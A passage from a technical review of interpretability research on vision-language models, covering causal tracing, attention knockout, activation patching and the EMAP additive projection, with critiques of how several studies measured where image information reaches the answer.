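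The experiment's design favours the second explanation. BLIP's question encoder reads the patch vectors in every layer, and those vectors stay corrupted in the restored run. If the analyst restores a token's state at layer 5, layers 6 to 11 add corrupted image information to it again, whereas a state restored at layer 11 goes straight to the decoder. The last layer could therefore stand out even if the model had collected the colour much earlier. The decoder has the same problem, because all its layers read the question encoder's output, which is still corrupted.

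The noise is another weak point. According to the paper, the researchers multiplied each image's patch vectors by one random value, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. If this value was a single number, the corrupted vectors were stretched or reversed copies of the originals and still contained the colour information, but in a form the model could not use. That might help explain why more noise did not always lower performance.

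An analyst can avoid the repeated corruption by changing the visual tokens a layer reads instead of a text token's representation. Each cross-attention layer computes its own keys and values from the visual tokens, so the analyst can give one layer the clean tokens and all the others the corrupted ones. If the answer recovers, reading the clean tokens at that layer is enough. Corrupting the tokens for only one layer tests whether the model needs clean tokens there.

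### What BLIP's cross-attention heads do

Golovanevsky and colleagues returned to BLIP in 2024, in the study that compared noise with pairs of real images. Their pipeline, NOTICE, also traces individual attention heads. The images in each pair differ mainly in one property, such as the animal lying on grass (a puppy or a goat), the state of an object, or the expression on a face (happy or angry). The question offers two answers, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?". The researchers ran BLIP on both images. In the run on the second image, they replaced the output of one cross-attention head at the position of the correct answer word with that head's output from the run on the first. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the two answers' scores. They also repeated the test by changing the answer options instead of the image.

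Three heads had effects more than two standard deviations above the average in all three datasets. The model has 144 such heads, so about three would pass this threshold by chance in any single test. The result is evidence only because the same heads passed repeatedly.

| Head | Matters when the researchers change | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | the text | spread evenly, with less weight on outlier patches |
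| Layer 3, head 0 | the text or the image | the object that the word names |
| Layer 5, head 3 | the image | away from the object, towards outlier patches |

The head in layer 3 is the easiest to interpret. For "puppy" it attended to the puppy, and for "anger" it attended to the mouth, although the picture contains no object called "anger". In LLaVA, by contrast, the heads that mattered for both text and image mainly reduced attention to outlier patches, which are background patches that, much like the sinks above, receive very high average attention.

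The patching shows that these heads matter, but Golovanevsky and colleagues infer their roles from attention maps, which have the limits of attention weights. For example, they call the role of the layer 5 head "object suppression" because it attends away from the named object. Yet its output changes the answer when the image changes, so it must pass on some information about the image. The outlier patches may hold information about the whole image, which the head reads. Alternatively, its weights on the object may be low while the value vectors there are long. Computing the contributions $c_{t,i}$ for this head would show which tokens its effect comes from. Its attention pattern also varies between datasets, and was more evenly spread on the face images.

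### Interventions in large gated models

BLIP is small and has no gates, and causal studies of large gated models are very rare. Early in 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* described causal tracing of multimodal models in general as relatively limited. Later work has mostly covered models that use token insertion, including all those that Salazar and colleagues patched. For gated models, Lee and colleagues' trimming study removes visual tokens, and a 2026 study ablates whole layers.

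*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) reports the ablation on Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. The researchers switched off some of the model's cross-attention layers and tested it on up to 5,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives the scores as percentages of the full model's scores.

| Cross-attention layers kept | Multiple choice | Open questions | CV-Bench | Average |
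|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| Only those outside 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Layers 15 to 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |

If the layer numbers count all 100 layers of the language model, including the added cross-attention layers, then layers 10 to 65 contain 11 of the 20 added layers. The model performs almost normally on the tests with only these 11, but not with only the other 9.

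The 39.5 percent probably overstates what those other layers contribute, because a model can answer some questions without seeing the image. Without images, InternVL2 8B, a token-insertion model in the same study, keeps 39 percent of its score on the same multiple-choice tests and 51 percent on the same open questions. Llama's outer cross-attention layers alone did no better than this. The comparison is rough because the no-image scores come from a different model.

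The scores above 100 percent also need caution, because switching off layers may have improved the format of some answers rather than the model's use of the image. In the same evaluation, the full Llama model scored zero on POPE, a benchmark not included in this table, most likely because its answers were in the wrong format.

In Flamingo-3B the gates grew with depth, but in Llama the last third of the language model can do without cross-attention. If Llama's gates also grow with depth, ranking its layers by gate value would put some of the least necessary ones near the top. The ablation also weakens the objection that trimming leaves the first cross-attention layer intact. The 90B model performs almost normally on average with the earliest cross-attention layers switched off, so it probably does not depend on what the trimmed tokens contribute there. Combining trimming with the ablation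 would settle this, but nobody appears to have done so.

Switching off a layer shows that the model needs to read the image there, but not which visual tokens it reads. There seems to be no published study that changes one fact in an image and traces it through the cross-attention layers of a large gated model. A simple test would use two photographs that differ only in the colour of a traffic light. While running the model on the red one, the analyst would replace the visual tokens that cover the light with those from the green one, at one cross-attention layer or a group of neighbouring ones, and measure how far the answer moves towards "green". The encoder may have spread the colour to other tokens, so the analyst would repeat the test with a wider area and finally with the whole image.

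MOSS-VL, whose weights are public, would be a good model for this, with a few precautions. Its developers trained the language model along with the new layers, so switching off the cross-attention doesn't restore the original text model as it would in Flamingo. In videos, each frame adds a timestamp to the text, which can reveal when something happened without any cross-attention. Each frame also ends with a separator token that the cross-attention layers can read. Since this token shows no part of the picture, it could serve as an attention sink, and an analyst should record its attention weight separately.

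## Tracing how inserted visual tokens reach the answer

When a VLM places the visual tokens before the question in its input sequence, image information can reach the answer by two main paths. On the direct path, the last prompt position attends to the visual tokens. On the text-mediated path, question tokens attend to the visual tokens, and the last position then attends to the question tokens. An analyst needs an experiment to find out which path carries the answer, such as attention knockout, which blocks a path, or causal patching, which changes the information on the paths without blocking them.

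### How attention knockout works

Let $i$ be a position that reads and $j$ a position it reads from. To stop a set of readers $T$ from attending to a set of sources $S$ in layer $\ell$, the analyst extends the causal mask:

$$M^{(\ell)}_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>i,\ \text{or if } i\in T \text{ and } j\in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The blocked weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Suppose the last position gives 0.2 of its attention to visual tokens, 0.5 to the question and 0.3 to the chat template's markers. With the visual tokens blocked, the question gets 0.625 and the markers 0.375. A knockout therefore also amplifies everything that remains, which can cause part of the damage.

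Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the visual tokens stay in the sequence and the next layer can read them again. So analysts usually block a window of $k$ neighbouring layers and slide it through the model. This locates an effect only roughly. With $k=9$, an effect for the window centred on layer 10 could come from any of layers 6 to 14. Blocking all layers at once doesn't locate the effect, but it tests whether the model can answer without the connection.

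### General image information first, then the object

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied windows of nine layers to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question from GQA, about 920 of each, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and kept only those the model answered correctly. Their measure is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer,

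$$p_c=\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}\times 100,$$

with $p_1$ the probability before the knockout and $p_2$ the probability after it. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of −60 percent, though the answer may still be the most likely one.

In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the question's access to the image lowered the answer's probability at two depths. The fall averaged about 60 percent with the window centred on layers 0 to 4. Around layer 10, it averaged about 21 percent for four of the six question types and was smaller for the other two. Blocking the last position's access to the question lowered the probability most in the middle layers, by up to about 30 percent for questions about attributes. Blocking the last position's access to the image had a negligible effect, except for a slight one on open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?".

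To see what each transfer contained, Zhang and colleagues separated the visual tokens that overlapped the objects in the question from the other visual tokens. Blocking the other tokens caused most of the early fall, and blocking the object tokens caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first collect general information about the whole picture and then details of the relevant objects. The last position then picks up this information from the question tokens. The logit lens result is consistent with this order, since the answer became readable at the last position only in the middle layers.

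The comparison also needs to control for the number of tokens blocked. The background usually covers many more tokens than the objects do, so blocking it removes more attention, whatever the tokens contain. Blocking equally many tokens of each kind would show whether the early transfer concerns the scene as a whole. The printed mask formula also has its two indices reversed, so taken literally it would block only attention that the causal mask already forbids.

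### Descriptions from the prompt tokens alone

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, to "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs. While generating its descriptions, the model gave over 60 percent of its attention to the prompt's text, which made up less than 5 percent of the sequence. To find out what these text tokens contained, the researchers stopped every generated token from attending to the visual tokens.

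They scored the results by having a language model list the objects in the original and new descriptions. If the new description shares three objects with the original, adds three and misses six, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4. The average F1 score in this experiment was also 0.4. The new descriptions still included the main objects and some of their positions but lost details. For a picture of pigeons with a bagel, the new description mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel.

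The score fell to zero with the opposite block, which stopped the prompt's text tokens from attending to the visual tokens. In the published examples, the outputs were repeated apologies or statements that the model had no access to visual content, even though the generated tokens could still attend to every visual token. This looks more like a failure to detect that there was an image than a loss of detail.

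The transfer occurs at depths that only partly match LLaVA's. InternVL2-76B has 80 layers, and blocking access to the image in all layers except 20 to 40 still gave F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81. These scores were close to the highest achievable, because the judge's object lists varied even for equivalent descriptions. In relative depth, layers 20 to 40 include LLaVA's second transfer, but image access in the early layers, which mattered most in LLaVA, was not needed here. The two experiments differ in model, task and measure, so there is no way to tell which difference explains the mismatch.

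Kaduri and colleagues also tested what the prompt tokens store when the model processes the image before receiving the question. They processed the image with the request for a description, then asked yes-or-no questions from MME while giving the model only the stored prompt tokens. Accuracy was 46.7 percent on both colour and counting, no better than guessing, but 70.0 percent on recognising celebrities and 73.5 percent on scenes. With the full image, the model scored between 81 and 87 percent on these four tasks, so the text positions had stored a rough summary of the image. Adding the 5 percent of visual tokens with the most attention raised average accuracy over ten tasks from 61.0 to 81.5 percent, compared with 84.8 percent with the full image.

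The stored prompt was 60 tokens long, far more than the words "describe the image" would take up, so it presumably includes template markers. Studies that exclude those markers from the text can reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Causal patching and the restoration score

Patching requires two images for which the same question has different answers, such as a photograph with a red traffic light and a copy in which the light is green.

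1. Check that the model answers both correctly.
2. Run it on the green image and save the residual stream at the chosen positions after layer $\ell$.
3. Run it on the red image, replace the vectors at those positions with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue normally.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards "green".

Salazar and colleagues use a restoration score for the last step. Let $p_{\text{red}}$ and $p_{\text{green}}$ be the probabilities of the answer "green" in normal runs on the two images, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ its probability in the patched run. Then

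$$R=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{red}}}{p_{\text{green}}-p_{\text{red}}} .$$

If "green" has a probability of 0.02 on the red image, 0.92 on the green image and 0.65 after patching, the score is

$$R=\frac{0.65-0.02}{0.92-0.02}=0.70 .$$

The formula has the same form as the one for BLIP's causal tracing, but here the run that receives the vectors has an intact image. The inserted vectors therefore have to counteract real evidence for the other answer.

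The visual tokens' score starts near 1 because replacing all of them at the input amounts to swapping the image, and the last position's score ends at 1 because that position determines the answer after the final layer. These endpoints carry little information, so the useful evidence comes from the layers in between. If the question tokens' score rises in the middle layers while the visual tokens' score falls, the information has moved into the text. If the question tokens' score stays low and the last position's score rises as the visual tokens' score falls, the information has moved directly from the visual tokens to the last position.

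A patch at a single layer may not last, because question tokens patched at layer 12 can read the original visual tokens again at layer 13. Salazar and colleagues therefore also patched the question tokens in every layer, so that the text carried information from one image and the visual tokens carried information from the other. They then counted how often the answer followed the text and how often it followed the visual tokens.

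### Different paths for different tasks

The experiments used three kinds of question: what an object is (recognition), where one object is relative to another (relations), and where an object is in the picture (localisation). Each kind included both drawings of coloured shapes and photographs. The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, with repeat experiments on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The table shows the results of their three tests on Qwen3-VL-4B. The first column of results gives the percentage of answers that followed the patched text instead of the image. The second gives accuracy when the model received only noise as visual input and the text tokens came from a run on the real image. The last three give the percentage-point change in accuracy after blocking one connection in all layers.

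| Task | Answer follows patched text | Correct with noise image | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3 | 81.9 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
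| Relations, photographs | 91.4 | 94.9 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, photographs | 89.9 | 95.8 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

According to the patching results, recognition uses the direct path and relations use the text-mediated one. Localisation uses the direct path for a single shape on a white background and the text-mediated path for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a busy scene the model has to find the object in question before it can give its position. The layer-by-layer curves agree with the all-layer results, and patching three neighbouring layers instead of one made no important difference.

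The pattern also held in larger models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, all the answers about relations between shapes followed the text, and none of the answers about recognition or localisation of shapes did. The 8B model deviated most, with 79.5 percent of its answers about relations between shapes following the text. InternVL3.5 behaved like Qwen, while LLaVA used the text for localisation even with simple shapes. When the researchers supplied the start of a longer answer, such as "The star is located at the", Qwen3-VL-4B used the same paths. This is a limited test of longer outputs, since the model still had to produce just one decisive word.

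Some of these results rest on less data than others. The test of recognition in photographs uses only 61 image pairs, and the two pictures in a pair show different scenes, so they differ in much more than the object. LLaVA answered 28.5 percent of the questions about relations between shapes correctly, little better than guessing. Few image pairs are usable there, because the model must answer correctly for both images.

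### What a model uses and what it can do without

The methods' results differ most clearly on recognition. Patching shows that the answer comes directly from the visual tokens, yet blocking the last position's access to them does not reduce accuracy. Both results can be true because, as the noise experiment shows, the question tokens also hold a usable copy of the object's identity, and the model uses this copy when the direct path is blocked.

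If two paths can each deliver the right answer, blocking either one alone leaves accuracy at 100 percent, and an analyst who runs only those two knockouts might conclude that the model uses neither. This may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that image information reaches the answer through the question, while Neo and colleagues had found evidence that models read objects directly. Three of the six GQA question types also list the possible answers, which makes even recognition rely more on the text.

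Salazar and colleagues describe the text-mediated path as the fallback, but their table suggests that other paths can also substitute for it. For relations between shapes, 98 percent of answers followed the patched text, yet accuracy was still 89.5 percent when the question tokens had no access to the image. The information must have arrived either directly or through the template's markers, but the researchers left open which. The substitute worked much less well in photographs, where accuracy on relations dropped from 85.1 to about 50 percent.

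LLaVA's results are harder to explain. Its recognition of shapes also looked direct under patching, yet blocking the question's access to the image lowered accuracy from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same as its score with no image. LLaVA's question tokens may need information from some image, but not necessarily the right one. Patching can't detect this need because both images in a pair provide the general information that a picture of a shape is present. This would fit the large early effect in LLaVA and the apologies from InternVL2. Alternatively, the knockout may disrupt the question tokens by redirecting a large share of their attention.

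Patching makes two sources conflict and shows which one the answer follows, but in an ordinary run they agree and the model may draw on both. A score based on probabilities can also hide the weaker source. Suppose the original answer leads the only alternative by 10 logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If patching the text cuts the lead to 5, the original answer's probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993 and the restoration score is less than 0.01, although the text supplied half of the lead. Reporting the difference in logits as well would show the text's contribution.

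The three tests therefore answer different questions:

- Patching between two real images shows which positions decide the answer when all paths are open.
- Knockout shows whether the model needs a connection.
- Patching text into a run without a usable image shows whether the text alone is enough.

A fourth run can check the mask by blocking every position after the image, including the markers, from attending to it. Accuracy should fall to the no-image baseline. If it doesn't, the mask has a gap.

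### When patching the text changes nothing

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the text-mediated path altogether. The researchers showed VLMs pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. They then inserted vectors from a run on an ordinary yellow banana and counted how often the answer changed from blue to yellow. They did this at a single layer in each model, close to where the logit lens at the last position first favours the colour in the picture over the usual one.

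The table shows four of the nine patched models, with 100 pictures each. The crossover layer is each model's average, and the other columns give the percentage of answers that flipped.

| Model | Crossover layer | All positions patched | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 13.5 of 32 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19.8 of 28 | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 21.2 of 32 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
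| Qwen2-VL 72B | 45.6 of 80 | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, patching the text tokens flipped 0 to 2 percent of answers, and patching the last position flipped 0 to 1 percent. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the text tokens provide no causal information about the decision. They also conclude that patching only the last position, a standard method for language models, does not work for VLMs because image information is spread over many tokens.

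The conflict study's task can explain its result for the text. The colour of one named object is a simple attribute, much closer to recognition than to relations, and Salazar and colleagues also found that patching the text had no effect on recognition. The conflict study does not show what would happen with a question about relative position.

For the last position, the choice of layer seems to be the better explanation. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) patched every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B using 100 pairs of pictures that differed in the number of black dots. Before layer 15 of 28, the visual tokens decided the count. Their influence then dropped sharply, while that of the last position rose to a peak at layer 23. A patch to the last position around layer 18 or 20 could easily come too early, because later layers would read the original colour from the visual tokens again.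 The last position is therefore a good place to patch a VLM if the patch comes late enough.

This also shows that a logit lens reading can mean little on its own. By the layer the authors chose, the last position had begun to favour the colour in the picture, but replacing its vector almost never changed the answer.

The effect depends on which positions are patched, as well as on task and layer. In Qwen2-VL 7B, patching all positions flipped 82 percent of answers and patching only the visual tokens flipped 57 percent, while patching only the text or only the last position flipped no appreciable number. The other positions may hold copies of the original colour that are too weak to decide the answer alone, but strong enough to stop some answers from flipping when only the visual tokens are patched. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat the absence of flips from yellow to blue as evidence about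 the direction of the effect, but every inserted vector came from a picture of an object in its usual colour, so nothing in the experiment pushed answers away from that colour.

The counting result also complicates the idea that complex tasks rely on information passing through the text tokens. Counting requires the model to combine evidence from the whole image, but patching the instruction's tokens had a negligible effect, so the number seems to have passed from the visual tokens to the last position without going through the question. The dots appeared on a plain background, like the shapes in the localisation test, and photographs might give a different result. To separate the effect of the task from that of the layer, an analyst could use one set of photographs, ask about both the colour and the relative position of the same objects, and patch each group of tokens at every layer.

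### Sound, video and the order of the prompt

The same methods apply to models that also take audio input. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, applied knockout in windows of seven layers to Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which receives video and sound as interleaved tokens. They asked multiple-choice questions about people speaking, such as what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket.

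In the middle layers, blocking the question's access to video or sound lowered the probability of the answer. In later layers, the important connection was from the question to the last position, and blocking the last position's direct access to video or sound made little difference. Information for questions that could be answered from the picture came mainly from the video, while questions about spoken words drew on both video and sound.

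The route changed when the prompt mixed separate pictures and sound clips, such as four images followed by a question and then a recording to match to one of the images. In that case, information moved from the images and the question to the recording, and from there to the last position. A second route ran from the images through the letters of the answer options. Blocking the last position's access to the letters of the wrong options raised the probability of the right answer, so the options appear to compete.

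Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that later tokens collect the information because the causal mask lets them read everything before them. If so, whether a route is "text-mediated" may partly depend on token position, and the question would usually collect the information because it usually comes last. The experiments used knockout and multiple-choice prompts, both of which tend to bring out routes through the text. The researchers propose patching to check the routes under normal conditions.

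In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B to choose between a correct Italian description of a silent video and a slightly altered one. They found that here too, visual information entered the text mainly at the tokens of the answer options, where nouns were especially important.

They blocked each part of the prompt from reading the video at every layer and used the logit lens to track the models' preference across layers. Such curves show where the preference becomes readable after a complete block. They can resemble curves from a sliding window, but they do not show in which layer the video information crossed over.

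### Why attention to the image is a poor guide

A model may still be using an image when the last position gives it almost no attention. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Table to Cell*, report zero or negligible attention to image positions in Qwen3-VL-8B when it works with tables, so their method for checking its reasoning uses only attention to the table's text. That may be a sensible choice for tables available as text, but the measurement doesn't show that such a model would make no use of a picture.

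Information from the image may already have reached the question tokens. In the knockout experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B still answered about as well as before when the last position's attention to the image was set to zero in every layer. To support a claim that a model ignores an image, an analyst should record the attention to the image from all later positions in all layers, then swap the image and see whether the answer changes.

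A softmax gives every unmasked position some weight, however small, so a weight of exactly zero suggests rounding, a mask, or a run in which the image was missing.

High attention can also be misleading. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the last position's attention to video rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced the rise to a few visual tokens with very long vectors, which acted as attention sinks. When they stopped the last position from attending to any video token in layers 31 to 35, accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 42.24 percent. Blocking attention from all text tokens to both video and sound in those layers gave 42.52 percent.

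### Important tokens outside the object

It is natural to expect that the visual tokens with the most influence on an answer will lie on the object in question. Kumar S and colleagues tested this by restoring single vectors in the vision encoder after corrupting the image. For each vector they compared the share of the lost score that it recovered, $\Gamma$, with the overlap between its patch $P$ and the box $B$ around the object:

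$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,B)=\frac{|P\cap B|}{|P\cup B|}.$$

In CLIP, the correlation between how much of the score a vector recovered and how much it overlapped with the object's location was 0.062 over 100 examples. For the encoders of six larger VLMs, it was between −0.02 and 0.09. In one example, a vector that recovered 0.718 of the score had an overlap of 0.049, and several other influential vectors had no overlap. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a vector can be causally important without being tied to the object's location.

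The vectors with zero overlap support this, but the other two figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A patch is much smaller than most objects, so its overlap is low even when it lies entirely inside the box. If the box has the area of 20 patches, each patch within it scores 1/20, or 0.05. The vector with an overlap of 0.049 may therefore have been on the object.

We should also expect a low correlation if only a few vectors matter. Suppose an encoder has 12 layers and 576 patches, an object covers 30 of the patches, and a single vector in one layer accounts for the whole effect. Even if that vector lies on the object, the correlation over all layers and patches is only about 0.05. It would be more informative to compare the share of the total effect that comes from patches inside the box with the share of the picture that the box covers.

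Tokens outside the object probably still influence the answer, since LLaVA also relied on the tokens next to it. An analyst who patches only the tokens inside the object's bounding box may find a weak effect and wrongly conclude that the visual tokens don't carry the answer. It is safer to patch all visual tokens first, then progressively smaller areas around the object, noting where the effect begins to weaken.

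### Patching models with several entry points

Patching is harder when a model adds image features at several layers. Qwen3-VL, the main model in Salazar and colleagues' experiments, does this in its first three layers. If the analyst replaces the visual tokens after layer 1, the model still adds features from the original image at layers 2 and 3. The tokens then mix features from two images, so a low restoration score could mean either that the visual tokens don't matter or that the later layers reintroduced the original image.

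The problem may be small for colour in Qwen3-VL, where the features added at later entry points had no effect on the answers in the recolouring test. It could be larger for fine detail, and it would affect most of the network in the LLaVA variant that adds encoder features at every fourth layer. The analyst can either patch after the last entry point or replace the added features along with the visual tokens. Knockout needs no correction, because the features are added at the visual positions, which the mask blocks whatever they contain.

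This test shows whether a patch covers every point where image features enter the language model. If the prompts are identical and the images are the same size, replacing the visual tokens at the input and all the features added later with those from a second image should reproduce the run on that image, apart from rounding. A restoration score clearly below 1 means that some information from the original image is still reaching the model.

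## Separating uni-modal from fused processing

Patching and knockout show which positions an answer depends on, but not whether the computation at those positions combines image and text. Processing is uni-modal if it depends on only one of the two inputs, and fused if it depends on both together. For example, suppose a model is given photographs of traffic lights and asked either "Is the light red?" or "Is the light green?" It can identify the colour of the light from the image alone and the colour in the question from the text alone, but it needs both to answer yes or no.

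### Changing one input at a time

The most basic test keeps the image fixed, changes the text and compares the model's internal vectors. A vector that stays the same for every text reflects the image alone. Keeping the text fixed and changing the image likewise identifies vectors that reflect only the text.

For many vectors, the architecture determines whether the text can affect them. Under a causal mask, text cannot affect visual tokens placed before it. It also cannot affect the output of BLIP-2's Q-Former, though it can affect the output of InstructBLIP's. In the versions of BLIP-2 that use FlanT5, the text can affect the visual tokens once they are inside the language model's encoder, because that encoder has no causal mask.

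Vectors that cannot change are useful for checking the code. If a visual token's vector changes by more than a rounding error when only a later question is changed, the prompt template has probably put part of the text before the image.

When the visual tokens can depend on the question, almost any rewording will move them a little, so the size of the movement needs a comparison. For InstructBLIP, the analyst could start with "What colour is the light?" and measure how far the visual tokens move for a paraphrase, for a question about the number of cars, and for a different photograph. If the distances are 2, 6 and 20, the topic of the question affects what the Q-Former extracts, though much less than the picture does. If the paraphrase moves the tokens as far as the new question does, the test gives no evidence that the Q-Former selects information to suit the question.

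### Text that recodes visual tokens

Prompts usually put the image first. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) put the text first in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B to test how the text affects the visual tokens. Most of the images showed two or three coloured shapes, each covering a block of 4 × 4 visual tokens. The questions were about how many shapes had a given property, whether any did, or which shapes were in a given direction from another, as in "What shapes are above the green square?".

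A linear probe predicted from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, its accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text before the image was empty or only a caption. These controls are easy to pass, because neither an empty prompt nor a caption listing every object indicates which object matters. In the counting and yes-or-no tasks, the probe could also succeed by detecting that the text had mentioned the object's colour or shape. The spatial task is better evidence, since its questions don't name the object they are about.

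For the causal test, Song and colleagues asked the model pairs of questions about the same image, with a particular object relevant to only one of them. They subtracted the object's vectors when it was irrelevant from its vectors when it was relevant, and averaged the differences over many images. This gave each layer a direction that marks an object as relevant. They then added the direction to an object's visual tokens, or subtracted it, over 15 neighbouring layers. In a picture with one green shape, adding the direction to the tokens of a blue cross changed the model's answer to "How many green shapes are there?" from 1 to 2. For spatial questions, they added the direction to the wrong object's tokens and subtracted it from the right object's tokens, to make the model name the wrong object.

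On questions Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly, the edits changed about 60 percent of answers in the counting task and, in the best cases, nearly all answers in the other two. Random directions of the same length changed fewer answers. The researchers used only strengths at which random directions had little effect, so general damage to the tokens probably doesn't explain the changes. Directions from one task mostly worked on the others, although the spatial one transferred poorly to counting. Directions computed from the drawings also worked on photographs.

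In later layers, the question strengthened the representation of the relevant object's colour and shape. Song and colleagues computed a direction for each colour and shape by subtracting the average vector of all objects from the average vector of objects with that property. When a spatial question picked out an object, its visual tokens moved further along the directions for its own colour and shape. They moved much less along the directions for properties absent from the image. The shift began several layers after the probe could first identify the relevant object.

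To test whether this strengthening matters, they froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards. Freezing reduced the correct colour's lead over the other object's colour, whichever layer it started from. But it also stops all later updates to those tokens, including any unrelated to the question. Replacing the tokens with ones from a run with a neutral prompt would isolate the question's effect.

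These results show fused processing at the visual positions, but only for prompts that begin with text. When the same models receive the image first, any fusion has to happen at the text positions.

### EMAP: the best additive prediction

A score that responds to both inputs may still be a sum of two separate contributions. For example, the wording of a question may make "yes" more likely whatever the picture shows, while a bright picture makes "yes" more likely whatever the question is. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) developed EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection) to separate such sums from real interactions. EMAP takes a model's score $f(t,v)$ for text $t$ and image $v$ and finds the closest function of the form $f_T(t)+f_V(v)$.

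The analyst first runs the model on every combination of $N$ texts and $N$ images, including those that don't belong together. The additive prediction for pair $i$ is then

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}f(t_i,v_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

This is the text's average score over all images, plus the image's average score over all texts, minus the overall average, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice. (One equation in the paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but the algorithm subtracts it.) In this example, the scores are fully additive:

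| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Text 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For text 1 and image 1, the prediction is $2+2-1=3$, and the other three cells also come out exactly right. The traffic lights are different. Let the score be 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no":

| | Red light | Green light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the light red?" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
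| "Is the light green?" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every prediction is now $0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$, so the model can no longer answer. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive prediction has a smaller squared error over all combinations. This prediction is also unique, because moving a constant from the text part to the image part leaves the sum unchanged.

They compared the accuracy of several models before and after the projection. As a check, they created a dataset in which the label depended on the product of text and image features. They also tested LXMERT on two question-answering datasets designed to require both inputs, and several models on seven tasks built from social media posts. The table shows five of these ten comparisons, in percent. Its last column shows the score for always giving the same answer. The task about whether the image adds meaning uses an F1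 score, and the others use accuracy.

| Task | Model | Original | EMAP | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | polynomial SVM | 99.6 | 49.4 | about 50 |
| VQA 2.0 | LXMERT | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | LXMERT | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets | polynomial SVM | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Whether a tweet's image adds meaning | LXMERT with added linear scores | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

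The projection removed nearly all of the performance on the synthetic data and much of it on the question-answering datasets, but it made almost no difference on six of the seven social media tasks. On tweet sentiment, for example, the SVM scored 80.9 percent and its additive projection scored 80.7. A purely additive linear model scored 76.1 percent, so comparing the SVM only with that model would have overstated how much the SVM gained from interactions between image and text.

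### Using EMAP on a generative model

The 2020 study covers only classifiers, such as LXMERT, which answers questions by choosing from a fixed list of about 3,100 answers for VQA 2.0 and 1,800 for GQA. The formula also works for a generative VLM if the analyst scores a fixed set of possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, however, the letter A may stand for "red" in one question and "three" in the next, so an image can't favour A without the question. Almost any use of the image would then look like an interaction. Yes-or-no answers, or a list of words shared by all questions, avoid this problem.

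Computation is another limit, since 500 pairs require 250,000 combinations. Many of these are strange inputs, such as a question about a banana with a photograph of a street, and the model's scores for them influence the projection as much as its scores for the real pairs.

The result also depends on the scale. If the additive scores 3, 1, 1 and −1 are logits for "yes" against "no", the probabilities are 0.95, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27, which are not additive. Hessel and Lee apply the projection to logits, so results based on probabilities aren't directly comparable with theirs.

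Because the formula treats each output dimension separately, an analyst can also apply it to internal vectors. With two images and two questions, a vector $h$ is additive if

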